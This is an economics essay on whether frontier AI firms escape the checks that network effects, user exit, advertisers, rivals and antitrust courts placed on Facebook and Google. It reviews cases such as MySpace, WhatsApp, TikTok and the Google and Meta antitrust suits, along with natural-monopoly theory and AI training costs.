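# Whether frontier AI escapes the limits that once checked dominance by technology firms

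## What are network effects, and how did they make technology firms depend on users?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier firms are the companies that train them. Since 2023, economists and competition authorities have asked whether these firms will dominate their market, as Google came to dominate web search and Facebook came to dominate social networking, and what could restrain them if they did.

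The older technology firms drew their strength from their users. People joined Facebook largely because other people had joined it, and they stayed because the others stayed. This gave the firm power over its users but also made it depend on them, since its product, revenue and position would all have suffered if they had left. A frontier AI firm's strength lies in what its models can do, and it is less clear that losing users would damage that.

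### How one user adds value for another

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The simplest kind is a direct network effect, as in a social network, where each person who joins gives the existing members one more person to reach, even if the firm never improves the software. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) uses the telephone as an example and presents an early model of several firms competing to sell products with network effects.

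In that model a buyer will pay up to *r* + *v*(*y*). The first term is what the product is worth to the buyer on its own, and the second is what an expected network of *y* users adds. The added value rises with *y*, though by less and less as the network grows. The price a firm can charge is then

*p* = *A* + *v*(*y*) − *z*,

where *A* is the highest stand-alone value that any buyer places on the product and *z* is the total number of units that all firms sell. If buyers come to expect a smaller network, *v*(*y*) falls, and for a given total output the firm's price falls by the same amount. Expectations can also fulfil themselves. When buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. With identical costs and tastes, a market can therefore end up with one seller or with several, depending on what buyers believed at the start.

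Other network effects are indirect. Buyers of a personal computer gain little directly from one another, but developers write more programs for a popular machine, so each buyer benefits when others buy it. Similarly, an app store with more phone owners attracts more developers, whose apps attract more phone owners. Rochet and Tirole (2002), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, analysed businesses of this kind as platforms that must "get both sides on board". Such a firm must decide both how much to charge in total and how to split the charges between the two sides. Makers of video game consoles, for instance, treated players as a loss leader and earned their money from royalties on games. In the simplest version of the model, the volume of business on a platform is the share of buyers willing to use it multiplied by the share of sellers willing to use it, so halving both shares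 reduces the volume by three quarters.

The data-driven network effect is newer, and a search engine is the usual example. Queries and clicks show what users wanted, and the firm uses records of them to rank results for later users. *Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) defines the effect as a decrease in the cost of each further improvement in quality as a firm gathers more information about its users. Unlike someone choosing a social network, a person choosing a search engine does not need to guess what others will choose and can pick whichever engine works best today. The advantage is also hard to copy, because a rival that hires the leader's engineers still lacks the leader's records.

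In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, such a market nearly always "tips", meaning that one firm takes almost all of it, and afterwards neither firm has much reason to innovate. This result depends on their assumption that quality has no upper limit, so the leader's cost advantage never runs out. Actual returns to data may be modest. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) uses internal records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to estimate what Bing would gain from Google's much larger store of queries and clicks. The share of results pages on which users click, a common measure of relevance, would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. The paper describes this estimate as more speculative than its other results because it requires strong assumptions. The AI industry calls the same loop the "data flywheel", in which more users yield more data, which improves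 the model and so attracts more users.

### What holds a customer in place

A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or data by moving to a rival. According to *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), switching costs arise when a customer's purchases today must fit that customer's own earlier ones, as when a company has years of files in one supplier's format. Network effects arise when a customer's purchases must fit other people's. A network therefore creates what Farrell and Klemperer call "collective switching costs", because even if every member of a group prefers a new service, each will wait for the others to move first.

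Either kind of tie can give a firm market power, the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing its customers. Firms anticipate this, so they compete for customers before the tie forms, often with very low introductory prices. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff". In simple models, the early bargain fully compensates customers for the later high price, but they think it usually falls short in practice.

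Customers also stay with a product even when switching is easy. Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment with 2,354 desktop internet users and offered some of those who used Google $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks. Of these, 58 percent accepted, and a third of those who switched kept Bing afterwards, when they could choose freely and were no longer paid. The researchers fitted a model to the results and estimated that switching costs were close to zero, but that 34 percent of users were persistently inattentive to the choice. Many of the others had never tried the alternative and underrated it. Low switching costs therefore do not guarantee that customers will leave a firm that performs badly.

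Many customers multihome, meaning they use several competing services at once. Rochet and Tirole illustrate the effect with payment cards. If Visa lowers its charge to shops, shops become more willing to refuse the more expensive American Express card, but only if most American Express customers also carry a Visa. Card companies therefore face more pressure to lower their charges to shops when cardholders carry both cards.

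### Why the same users can lock a firm in and bring it down

A network of *n* users has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links between pairs, so a network of 1,000 people has 499,500. A rival with 500 users has half as many people but only 124,750 links, about a quarter as many, which gives anyone considering a move a strong reason to stay. This effect is called lock-in. If half of the larger network's users leave, it also drops to 124,750 links and loses about three quarters of what it offered. Each remaining member then has 499 possible contacts instead of 999, and so has a reason to leave too.

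Counting links probably overstates the damage when users leave. Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly argued that a network's value grows only as *n* log(*n*), because most people care about few of their possible contacts. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard and the best-known advocate of the view that value grows with the square of the number of users, defended that view against them in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking*. On the *n* log(*n*) formula, losing half of 1,000 users destroys about 55 percent of the total value, but each remaining user loses only about 10 percent and so has much less reason to leave than under Metcalfe's formula. The damage also depends on who leaves. David Evans and Richard Schmalensee, in an essay for the Cato Institute, point out that a diner who wants Italian food in Boston gains nothing when a booking service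 lists Thai restaurants in Chicago.

Evans and Schmalensee's larger point is that network effects also run in reverse. Each customer who leaves leads others to leave, as when a dying shopping mall loses visitors, then shops, then more visitors. Multihoming makes the decline easier to start, because people can try a new service without giving up the old one. MySpace and AOL's messaging service both lost their users this way. Compatibility also makes it easier to leave, because when two networks connect, as telephone companies' do, customers can switch firms and keep their contacts. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility even when it would benefit society as a whole.

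Losing users harms a firm more quickly under some of the three kinds of network effect than others. When people leave a social network, it immediately gets worse for everyone who remains. A search engine that loses half its users still has its old records, so its results are just as good at first. The damage comes later, as the records age and a rival gathers new ones. Departing users erode a firm's advantage more slowly when more of that advantage comes from something the firm owns.

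### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for this kind of discipline in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers or members who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change it from within, which he called voice. Managers notice exit easily because revenue falls, but they learn little from it about what went wrong. They can learn the reasons through voice, but complaining takes effort, and managers can ignore it if the people complaining have nowhere else to go. Exit can also weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would have been the most effective critics.

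Network effects change how much power users have when they quit or complain. One person who quits a social network gives up a great deal, and the firm loses almost nothing. When a large group quits together, the firm loses their business and the service also becomes less valuable to those who stay. Complaints from such a group therefore carry a threat. If a firm's product would be just as good without the people complaining, they can only threaten to stop paying for it.

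### Frontier models and the firms that train them

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer, a picture or a working program. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. Training creates the model by repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve the outputs. Much of this training uses text that people wrote, but a growing part uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Training and inference both require compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres.

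A firm pays to train a model once, whether the model then serves one customer or a billion. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares this with a railway, where laying the track is expensive but carrying one more passenger is cheap, though it rejects the conclusion that one firm must therefore supply the whole market. Inference is cheap per request but not free. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) notes that it uses substantial compute and energy, so providers charge for their better models, whereas search engines and social networks could cover their very small costs per user with advertising. A firm can also run a trained model for its own purposes, without any outside customers.

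In early 2026 Goldstein and Salib counted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind "and maybe xAI" at the frontier. In December 2026 the strongest models open to the public come from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are some months behind them. Most of these open-weight models are Chinese.

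### The thesis in three claims

The idea that frontier AI escapes the old limits depends on three independent claims all being true: the firm has no network effects, its lead lasts, and no court or regulator can bind it. If a firm has no network effects but its lead soon fades, customers can still punish it by buying from whoever catches up. If the lead lasts but a court or regulator can bind the firm, it is dominant but still accountable.

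The thesis here starts from the claim that a frontier firm's strength no longer comes from its users. A model can write code as well for one customer as for a billion. Asoni and colleagues, three of whom have advised technology companies on AI antitrust matters, observe that most generative AI tools serve individuals and do not connect them to each other. Goldstein and Salib add that reinforcement learning has made user data less central to progress. Both points have been used to argue that the market will stay competitive, since a leader without network effects cannot rely on them to keep rivals out. The thesis here is that their absence also removes a check on the leader, because users could not ruin its product by leaving. Evidence that user data improves models in ways rivals cannot match by other means would weaken the claim. So would evidence that customers' payments fund the next round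 of training, since a firm that lost most of its customers would then fall behind the frontier. The claim would also be weaker if AI services began to link their users, as Asoni and colleagues think possible.

The lead must also last. The relevant measure is the lag between a frontier model reaching a score on some test and a follower's model reaching the same score. Goldstein and Salib argue that a model as good as today's best will be cheap to train six months later. If the lag stayed short and followers caught up at a small fraction of the leader's cost, that would count against a lasting lead, especially if customers treated the follower's model as good enough. If first place kept passing between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no single firm would have a lasting lead, though the three as a group still might.

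Finally, the thesis requires that no other check take the users' place. Groups such as courts, legislators, investors, chip suppliers and a firm's own employees might do so if they could hold the firm accountable, meaning that it would have to explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. If one of these groups made a frontier firm abandon something it wanted to do, and could use the same means again, that would be strong evidence against the claim that no such check exists. An unenforced statute or a promise the firm can withdraw would not refute that claim.

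## How well did dependence on users restrain earlier technology firms?

The thesis that frontier AI escapes an old limit holds only if that limit worked. Firms such as Facebook and Google faced four pressures, whose effects are easy to confuse: users could leave; advertisers could withdraw their money and outside developers could withdraw their apps; rivals could enter with a better product; and governments could sue under antitrust law.

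### Users who left or threatened to

MySpace is the best-known case of a network failing because its users left. News Corporation bought it in 2005 for $580 million. At its peak in late 2008, MySpace had about 76 million monthly visitors in the United States, according to the measurement firm comScore. Facebook overtook it there in the spring of 2009. News Corporation responded by rebuilding the site around music and entertainment in late 2010 and dismissing nearly half the staff a few months later, but the users did not come back. By May 2011 MySpace's American audience had fallen to about 35 million, and the next month News Corporation sold it for roughly $35 million.

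MySpace's users could leave for Facebook, which had been open to the general public since 2006. Their departure took MySpace from its peak to a distress sale in about two and a half years, but it came too late to correct anything. It mainly benefited Facebook, which became far more dominant than MySpace had ever been.

The threat to WhatsApp came faster and was milder. In early January 2021 WhatsApp, Facebook's messaging service, told its roughly two billion users to accept new terms by 8 February. Many took this to mean that Facebook would read their private messages, although the changes mainly concerned messages to businesses. The rival service Telegram reported 25 million new users in 72 hours, and Sensor Tower, which tracks app downloads, estimated that people installed Signal, another rival, about 7.5 million times in five days. On 15 January WhatsApp postponed the deadline to 15 May,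 and it later dropped a plan to restrict the accounts of people who refused, but it kept the new terms. People could install a rival app without deleting WhatsApp, so the downloads overstate how many left. By 2025 WhatsApp had more than three billion monthly users.

Most anger at technology firms changed users' behavior even less. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The scandal caused the largest fall in user sentiment in the company's history, according to the judgment of the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust suit against Facebook's owner. But Meta's researchers found no significant and consistent effects of sentiment on posting, commenting or advertising revenue. The Federal Trade Commission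 argued that unhappy users who kept using the apps must have had no alternative. The judge, James Boasberg, thought that the sentiment surveys mostly measured Meta's reputation in the news.

### Why people stayed

One explanation is collective switching costs, with each user waiting for the others to leave first. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this in experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, using real payments to encourage honest answers. They first asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. This is the usual way to value a free service. They then asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone at their university to deactivate together.

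In an earlier version of their paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) reported that the average user wanted $59 to leave TikTok while others stayed, and $47 to leave Instagram. But users would on average have paid $28 for a joint deactivation of TikTok that included them, and $10 for one of Instagram. The TikTok figures imply that being off the app was worth about $87 more to the average user when everyone else was off it too (59 + 28). By this measure, 64 percent of active TikTok users and 48 percent of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

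A firm in this position can have heavy use even when most users wish its product would disappear, and its managers could not learn this from any one person's departure. The experiment is limited because students on one campus probably feel left out more sharply than most adults do, and a four-week break is a poor guide to a permanent one. But it does measure these collective costs, and they exceed the value that users placed on the app itself.

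Leaving a search engine ought to be easier than leaving a social network, because users don't leave friends behind. Allcott and colleagues paid some Google users to try Microsoft's Bing. They offered another group no payment to switch, but made them choose a search engine and walked them through any change they wanted. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users in this group moved to Bing. Another group accepted $10 to make Bing their default for two days. The researchers then left them alone, and two months later 46 percent were still using Bing. Of those who stayed, 38 percent said they preferred Bing, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy.

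Users can discipline a search engine only if they notice when it gets worse. In one experiment, researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results for some participants, who rated the results as poorer but mostly kept using them. Bing's share fell by 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of this size, though the data would also fit a fall of up to 9 points. The court's 2024 ruling on Google's search monopoly also noted internal Google experiments in which a marked drop in quality would have cost the company little revenue, which is close to the definition of market power.

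Market failure explains only part of this inertia, because most people do prefer Google. In the researchers' model, removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality would raise Bing's share of American desktop search from 11 to 24 percent, still leaving Google with about three quarters. The experiment covered only desktop computers, its sample was richer and better educated than the country as a whole, and several of the researchers have worked for Microsoft or consulted for Google.

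A firm that can measure the threat of losing users can respond to it person by person. Meta tracks how each user reacts to advertisements and shows the most to those it expects to cut back their use least. The threat does restrain Meta, which shows fewer advertisements to people it expects to drift away, but it protects only users who are ready to leave. The share of posts that were advertisements in Facebook's mobile feed tripled between 2014 and 2022. Judge Boasberg did not count this as harm, because the advertisements had become more relevant and people seemed to mind them little. Users who were shown none spent only 7 percent more time on Facebook.

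### Advertisers and developers

Users of Facebook and Google pay nothing, so only advertisers can withhold money. In June 2020 a group of American civil rights organisations asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook in July, in protest at hate speech on the site. More than 1,000 joined, including Unilever and Coca-Cola. Facebook's shares fell by about 8 percent on 26 June, the day Unilever announced its decision. The same day Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company would label posts that broke its rules but stayed up because they were newsworthy, and would ban a wider range of hateful advertisements. Facebook later created a senior post for civil rights and agreed to an outside audit of some of its controls, but the organisers had asked for much more.

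The boycott barely showed in Facebook's revenue, which was 22 percent higher in the third quarter of 2020 than a year earlier. Facebook had more than nine million advertisers, and the hundred largest supplied only 16 percent of its revenue. It also sells advertising space by auction, so when a company such as Unilever stops bidding, the next bidder takes the space, usually at a slightly lower price. Advertisers have hurt firms that rely more on big brands. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and loosened its moderation, so many advertisers left that advertising revenue had fallen by about half, according to Musk in July 2023. The loss did not force Musk, who was prepared to bear it, to restore the old rules, and in 2024 the company sued an advertisers' group over what it called an illegal boycott.

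Outside developers had the most power over platforms that were still growing. Microsoft's phones failed partly because too few developers wrote apps for them. Once a platform dominates, developers depend on it instead. *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, argues that the large platforms used openness to grow and then denied it to others. Facebook, for example, had invited developers to build on its list of users' friends, but in 2013 it cut off Vine, a new video app owned by Twitter, within days of the app's launch. In 2023 Reddit, a discussion site, began charging developers for access to its data. Users protested alongside developers, and volunteer moderators closed thousands of forums for two days or longer. Reddit made exceptions for accessibility and moderation tools but otherwise kept the charges, and Apollo, a popular app for reading the site,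 shut down.

### Rivals

TikTok did more to change Facebook and Instagram than any scandal or boycott. It reached the United States in 2018, and as it spread among young adults, they cut their time on Facebook by a quarter. By 2021 Meta estimated that TikTok had reduced time spent on Facebook by 17 to 26 percent among users who had downloaded it. A document for Meta's board put the expected loss of advertising revenue at $3 billion. Meta copied TikTok's short videos under the name Reels, which it added to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. It spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 alone. The two apps became different products, and by January 2025 Americans were spending 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at content from their friends.

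TikTok got round Facebook's network effects because it hardly relied on connections between friends. Its main feed consists of videos by strangers, picked by an algorithm that predicts what each person will watch, so a newcomer's friends did not have to join first. In Boasberg's account, the important inputs had become a large library of videos and a good algorithm to recommend them, which TikTok and YouTube already had. Facebook's network still protected it from rivals that also relied on connections between friends, but much less from products that worked without them.

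Boasberg's best evidence that the apps compete came from John List, an economist whom Meta had hired as an expert witness. List tracked the phones of 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. Those people cut their use by about two thirds. To see what replaced it, List divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of people's time beforehand. A ratio above 1 means that the app is a substitute. Among people paid to use Facebook less, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat. India's 2020 ban on TikTok allowed a longer test. Nine months after the ban, Indians were spending over 60 percent more time on Facebook, while a weighted average of similar countries without a ban showed no change.

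The FTC objected that people will look for alternatives to any product once a monopolist has made it bad enough, so switching can appear even where competition has failed. Economists call this the Cellophane fallacy, after an antitrust case about the wrapping material. Boasberg replied that it could not explain the Indian result, or why TikTok and YouTube ranked so high among the substitutes. His answer to the concern Bursztyn and colleagues raise, that users may be caught in a collective trap, was weaker. He trusted what users did over what they told surveys, and noted that people to whom Meta gave Reels spent almost 50 percent more time on Instagram. But people caught in a collective trap also spend a lot of time on the app. Competition from TikTok forced Meta to make its apps harder to stop using, but that doesn't mean it made them what users would choose together. It also did little to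 improve privacy or reduce the number of advertisements. Reels carried few advertisements at first, and Meta has since been adding more.

Governments can also end this kind of competition suddenly. India was TikTok's largest foreign market when its government banned the app. In January 2025, a US law took TikTok offline for about half a day, and Americans used Instagram 58 to 72 percent more during that time than on earlier weekends.

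For a decade and a half, new competitors hardly restrained Google in search. Microsoft launched Bing in 2009 with more money than almost any other challenger could find, yet Google still has about 90 percent of the world market. Google finally became worried when chatbots began answering questions without showing a page of links.

### Courts

The US Department of Justice sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* that Google had maintained monopolies in search and search advertising through exclusive distribution agreements. Google paid about $26 billion a year under these agreements to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. Mehta treated scale as a large part of the harm, because the agreements kept rivals from gathering the user data they needed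 to improve. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Mehta accepted that generative AI might one day change search, but found that it had not yet removed the need for such data. Allcott and colleagues later estimated that Google's data would improve Bing's results only slightly, which casts some doubt on how much of Google's advantage came from data.

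AI had become central to the case by September 2025, when Mehta chose the remedies. No witness at the first trial had called it a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the second hearing did. Mehta observed that no new competitor had entered the search market, but that AI products "may yet prove to be game changers", in passages reproduced in Constellation Research's *US v. Google ruling*. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or, if other measures failed, its Android operating system. Instead, he banned exclusive contracts and imposed other rules on Google's conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which could include OpenAI and Anthropic. The remedies last six years, according to *Antitrust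 Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025), by the law firm Winston & Strawn.

Google may still pay to be the default, provided the deal is not exclusive. The Knight-Georgetown Institute objected in *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* that this leaves the central conduct in the case largely untouched. Both sides have appealed. The states that sued alongside the federal government told the appeals court that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google replied that it won by competing on the merits (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The outcome is still open, and the Justice Department and Google asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the suit began (Law360, *DOJ, Google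 Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). In a separate case over Google's advertising software, the judge also found an illegal monopoly and in September 2026 declined to break it up. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have now found Google guilty and left it with its competitive weapons. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs for the government in both cases.

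The government lost its case against Meta outright. The FTC had allowed Facebook to buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and in December 2020 it sued to undo both purchases. Its case depended on defining the market as apps for keeping up with friends, where Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a minor app called MeWe. Judge Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the market too, which left Meta with about 30 percent of the time people spent in it. Even without YouTube, Meta's share was 54 percent and falling, below the level at which American courts usually find a monopoly. He did not think scale kept rivals out, because TikTok already had more than 170 million American users. The AI that mattered to his decision was the kind that recommends videos, which had made users' ties to their friends less important.

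Timing was just as important, because the statute the FTC sued under allows an injunction only against a firm that is breaking the law or is about to, so the FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopoly in 2025. Boasberg accepted that the narrower market might have existed at the time of the purchases, or even when the FTC filed its complaint. His 2021 and 2022 rulings in the case had not mentioned TikTok. A firm can therefore hold a monopoly for eight years and still avoid an injunction if the case takes five more and a rival arrives in the meantime. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

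### How strong the old limits were

Exit by users was the quickest of the four checks, but it usually changed the least. WhatsApp responded within about ten days, but only by delaying its terms and explaining them better, and MySpace collapsed only because its users could move to Facebook. Advertisers won a few concessions from Facebook within weeks and then mostly came back, while developers rarely got a platform to change once it was dominant. Entry by a rival was by far the strongest check, and Meta began to reshape its apps within two years of TikTok's arrival. But Facebook was already fourteen years old when TikTok arrived, and Google went even longer without a serious challenger. Antitrust was the only check that could legally compel a firm to change, and both cases took about five years to reach a final judgment.

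Dependence on users was therefore a weaker limit than the thesis implies, and escaping it frees a frontier firm less than it might seem. Users restrained firms most when a rival gave them a reason to switch, so limits on dominance in AI depend mostly on whether new firms can afford to reach the frontier.

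## Do the costs of training and computing favour one firm or a few?

To challenge a frontier firm as TikTok challenged Facebook, a newcomer must first train a model that customers would accept in place of the leader's. Whether anyone can depends on how the cost of training compares with what customers will pay. If the cost is high enough, the market will support only one firm.

### What makes a market a natural monopoly

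A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Economists define it with a cost function, *C*(*q*), which gives the total cost of producing a quantity *q*. Costs are subadditive, and the market is a natural monopoly, if

*C*(*q*₁ + *q*₂) < *C*(*q*₁) + *C*(*q*₂)

however two firms divide the output between them.

Suppose that a firm pays *F* to train a model and then *c* to answer each request, so that answering *q* requests costs *C*(*q*) = *F* + *cq*. Two firms answering *q*₁ and *q*₂ requests would together pay 2*F* + *c*(*q*₁ + *q*₂). One firm could answer all the requests for *F* + *c*(*q*₁ + *q*₂), which is *F* less. This is true for any positive *F*, however small, so by this test almost all software is a natural monopoly. The test shows that a second firm would duplicate the training cost, but whether that matters depends on the size of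 the cost.

Goldstein and Salib illustrate the danger with a factory that could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If a second company built another, the two would undercut each other until the price fell to *c*, and neither would recover the cost of its factory. Companies would foresee this, so nobody would build the second factory. The reasoning fails if the first factory is already full, because making more balls then requires another factory, whoever owns it. It also fails if customers see the two products as different.

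### The case for concentration

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania applied this idea to AI in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). Because a firm trains a model only once, the average cost of a query keeps falling as the number of queries grows. Narechania concluded, in a passage quoted by Goldstein and Salib, that machine-learning applications "seem computationally subadditive". He also conceded that the fixed costs of software looked trivial beside those of a power plant and an electric grid, but frontier firms have since begun to spend on the scale of power companies.

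In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out that a developer also pays a smaller fixed cost to adapt its general model to each use. A firm that already sells its model to programmers can therefore start selling to hospitals for little more than the cost of adapting it, whereas a firm that builds a model only for medicine would have to recover the full cost of its model from hospitals. Economists call such savings economies of scope.

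The inputs are also scarce. Few people know how to train frontier models, and it takes years to learn, so higher salaries attract few new experts in the short run. The best researchers also want to work where the chips and other good researchers are, so a newcomer must pay them extra to leave. Nearly all developers bought their chips from Nvidia, which by a Wells Fargo estimate controlled 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. Google was an exception because it designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and trains its own models. A company that owns all these stages avoids paying a supplier's profit margin and could favour its own models when chips run short.

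Spending on compute for frontier systems had been growing about threefold a year. Korinek and Vipra argue that as this cost rises, a market of a given size can support fewer firms. They think this explains why the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.ai made deals in 2024 that sent their founders or staff to larger companies. But the market was growing too, and they could not tell whether the required investment or the expected profit would grow faster. They also noted that Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place on a leading ranking of models within 17 months of its founding, which showed that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter.

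### How large is the fixed cost beside demand?

Goldstein and Salib reply that even an enormous cost can be small relative to the market. They estimate that training a model like OpenAI's GPT-5 costs about $1 billion and running OpenAI's models for users costs about $5 billion, while revenue exceeds $10 billion. On these figures, adding a second identical firm would raise the total cost of serving the same customers from $6 billion to $7 billion, and the revenue would still cover both firms' costs if prices held.

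The $1 billion covers only the final training run, which produces the model that customers use. Before that run a developer pays for experiments, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only a tenth of it on final runs. The rest also belongs in *F*, because the firm would need the same research for one customer as for a billion.

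According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and that it had divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. These figures imply about $8 billion for each in 2025. The table shows what would happen if two identical firms split each company's customers.

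| | Fixed cost (*F*) | Cost of inference (*cq*) | One firm | Two firms | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib's example | $1bn | $5bn | $6bn | $7bn | 17% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (approximate) | $8bn | $8bn | $16bn | $24bn | 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | $6.8bn | $10.9bn | 60% |

Duplication looks much more expensive than Goldstein and Salib suggest once research is included. Revenue did not cover even one firm's compute in 2025, since Anthropic took in only $4.5 billion. But the table overstates the waste, because two firms would not run the same experiments. Goldstein and Salib point out that even leading experts disagree about which research will work, so several companies trying different approaches may discover more than one company could.

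Demand has also grown quickly. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In the first nine months of the year, it spent a little over four times as much on compute and infrastructure as in the same months of 2025, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Its quarterly revenue is now 1.72 times its compute bill, including compute for research. For Anthropic, at least, the market has recently grown faster than the cost of staying in it, which supports Goldstein and Salib's argument. OpenAI's position is less comfortable, since its revenue was running at about $25 billion a year in March 2026, half of what it planned to spend on compute that year.

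### Costs that fall and rise at the same time

Goldstein and Salib's second argument is that followers can wait for training to become cheaper. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, a follower could match today's best model for an eighth of its cost. Goldstein and Salib observe that the railways would not have been much of a natural monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen like this in the nineteenth century. Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in late 2024 spent a little over $5 million training a model that far outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4, the best model in 2023, had cost more than $100 million.

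But the cost of the largest training runs has been doubling every eight months, according to another Epoch AI estimate that Goldstein and Salib cite in a footnote. Both trends can hold at once. If a leader spends $1 billion on a model today, a follower can match that model in eight months for $500 million, but by then the leader is spending $2 billion on the next one. Eight months later, the follower needs $1 billion to match the $2 billion model, and the leader is spending $4 billion. On these trends, the follower always spends a quarter of what the leader is currently spending, but the follower's own costs still double every eight months.

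DeepSeek's $5 million figure also left out the cost of research. Goldstein and Salib answer that the research is now done, so others can repeat the result for about that sum. Denain and Wu examined the full compute costs of two other Chinese followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using the accounts both companies published when they listed their shares in January 2026. In the year or so before listing, MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. Final training runs made up about 23 percent of MiniMax's spending and 12 percent of Z.ai's, so the full cost was about four to eight times that of the final runs. Even so, each company spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent in 2024.

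If followers could copy the leaders' discoveries and skip the experiments, most of their compute should go into final training runs. MiniMax spent a larger share of its compute on final runs than OpenAI did, but excluding its video models lowers that share to about 12 percent, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few for a firm conclusion. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that leaders also have advantages in efficiency. They can test whether an idea still works at large scale, and some inventions save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does.

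### What an eighth of the compute buys

A third reason to expect close competition is that returns to compute diminish. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Loss fell smoothly as training compute rose, in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05.

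With an exponent of 0.05, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. A follower with an eighth of the leader's compute has a loss about 11 percent higher (8^0.05 ≈ 1.11). The exponent dates from 2020 and describes training on text, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training, so it is a poor guide to the size of today's gaps. But it explains why Goldstein and Salib expect rivals to offer models nearly as good as the leader's for far less money.

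A small gap in loss may still matter a great deal to customers. Loss is an average over all text, and any decent model predicts much of that text easily, so a small difference in the average can mean a large difference on difficult material. Errors also accumulate in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake in 37 percent of attempts, but at 98 percent it will do so in only 13 percent.

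Mistakes can also cost much more than the model does. If each failed task wastes $1,000 of an engineer's time, a model that fails five fewer times in a hundred is worth $50 more per task, and many customers would pay several times the follower's price for it. For easy requests, the difference is worth almost nothing. In blind comparisons of answers to everyday requests in November 2024, people preferred the top-ranked model to the runner-up about 55 percent of the time, according to rankings that Korinek and Vipra reproduce. A leader can therefore charge a high price only for work that cheaper models fail at, and it has to keep adding to that work as those models improve.

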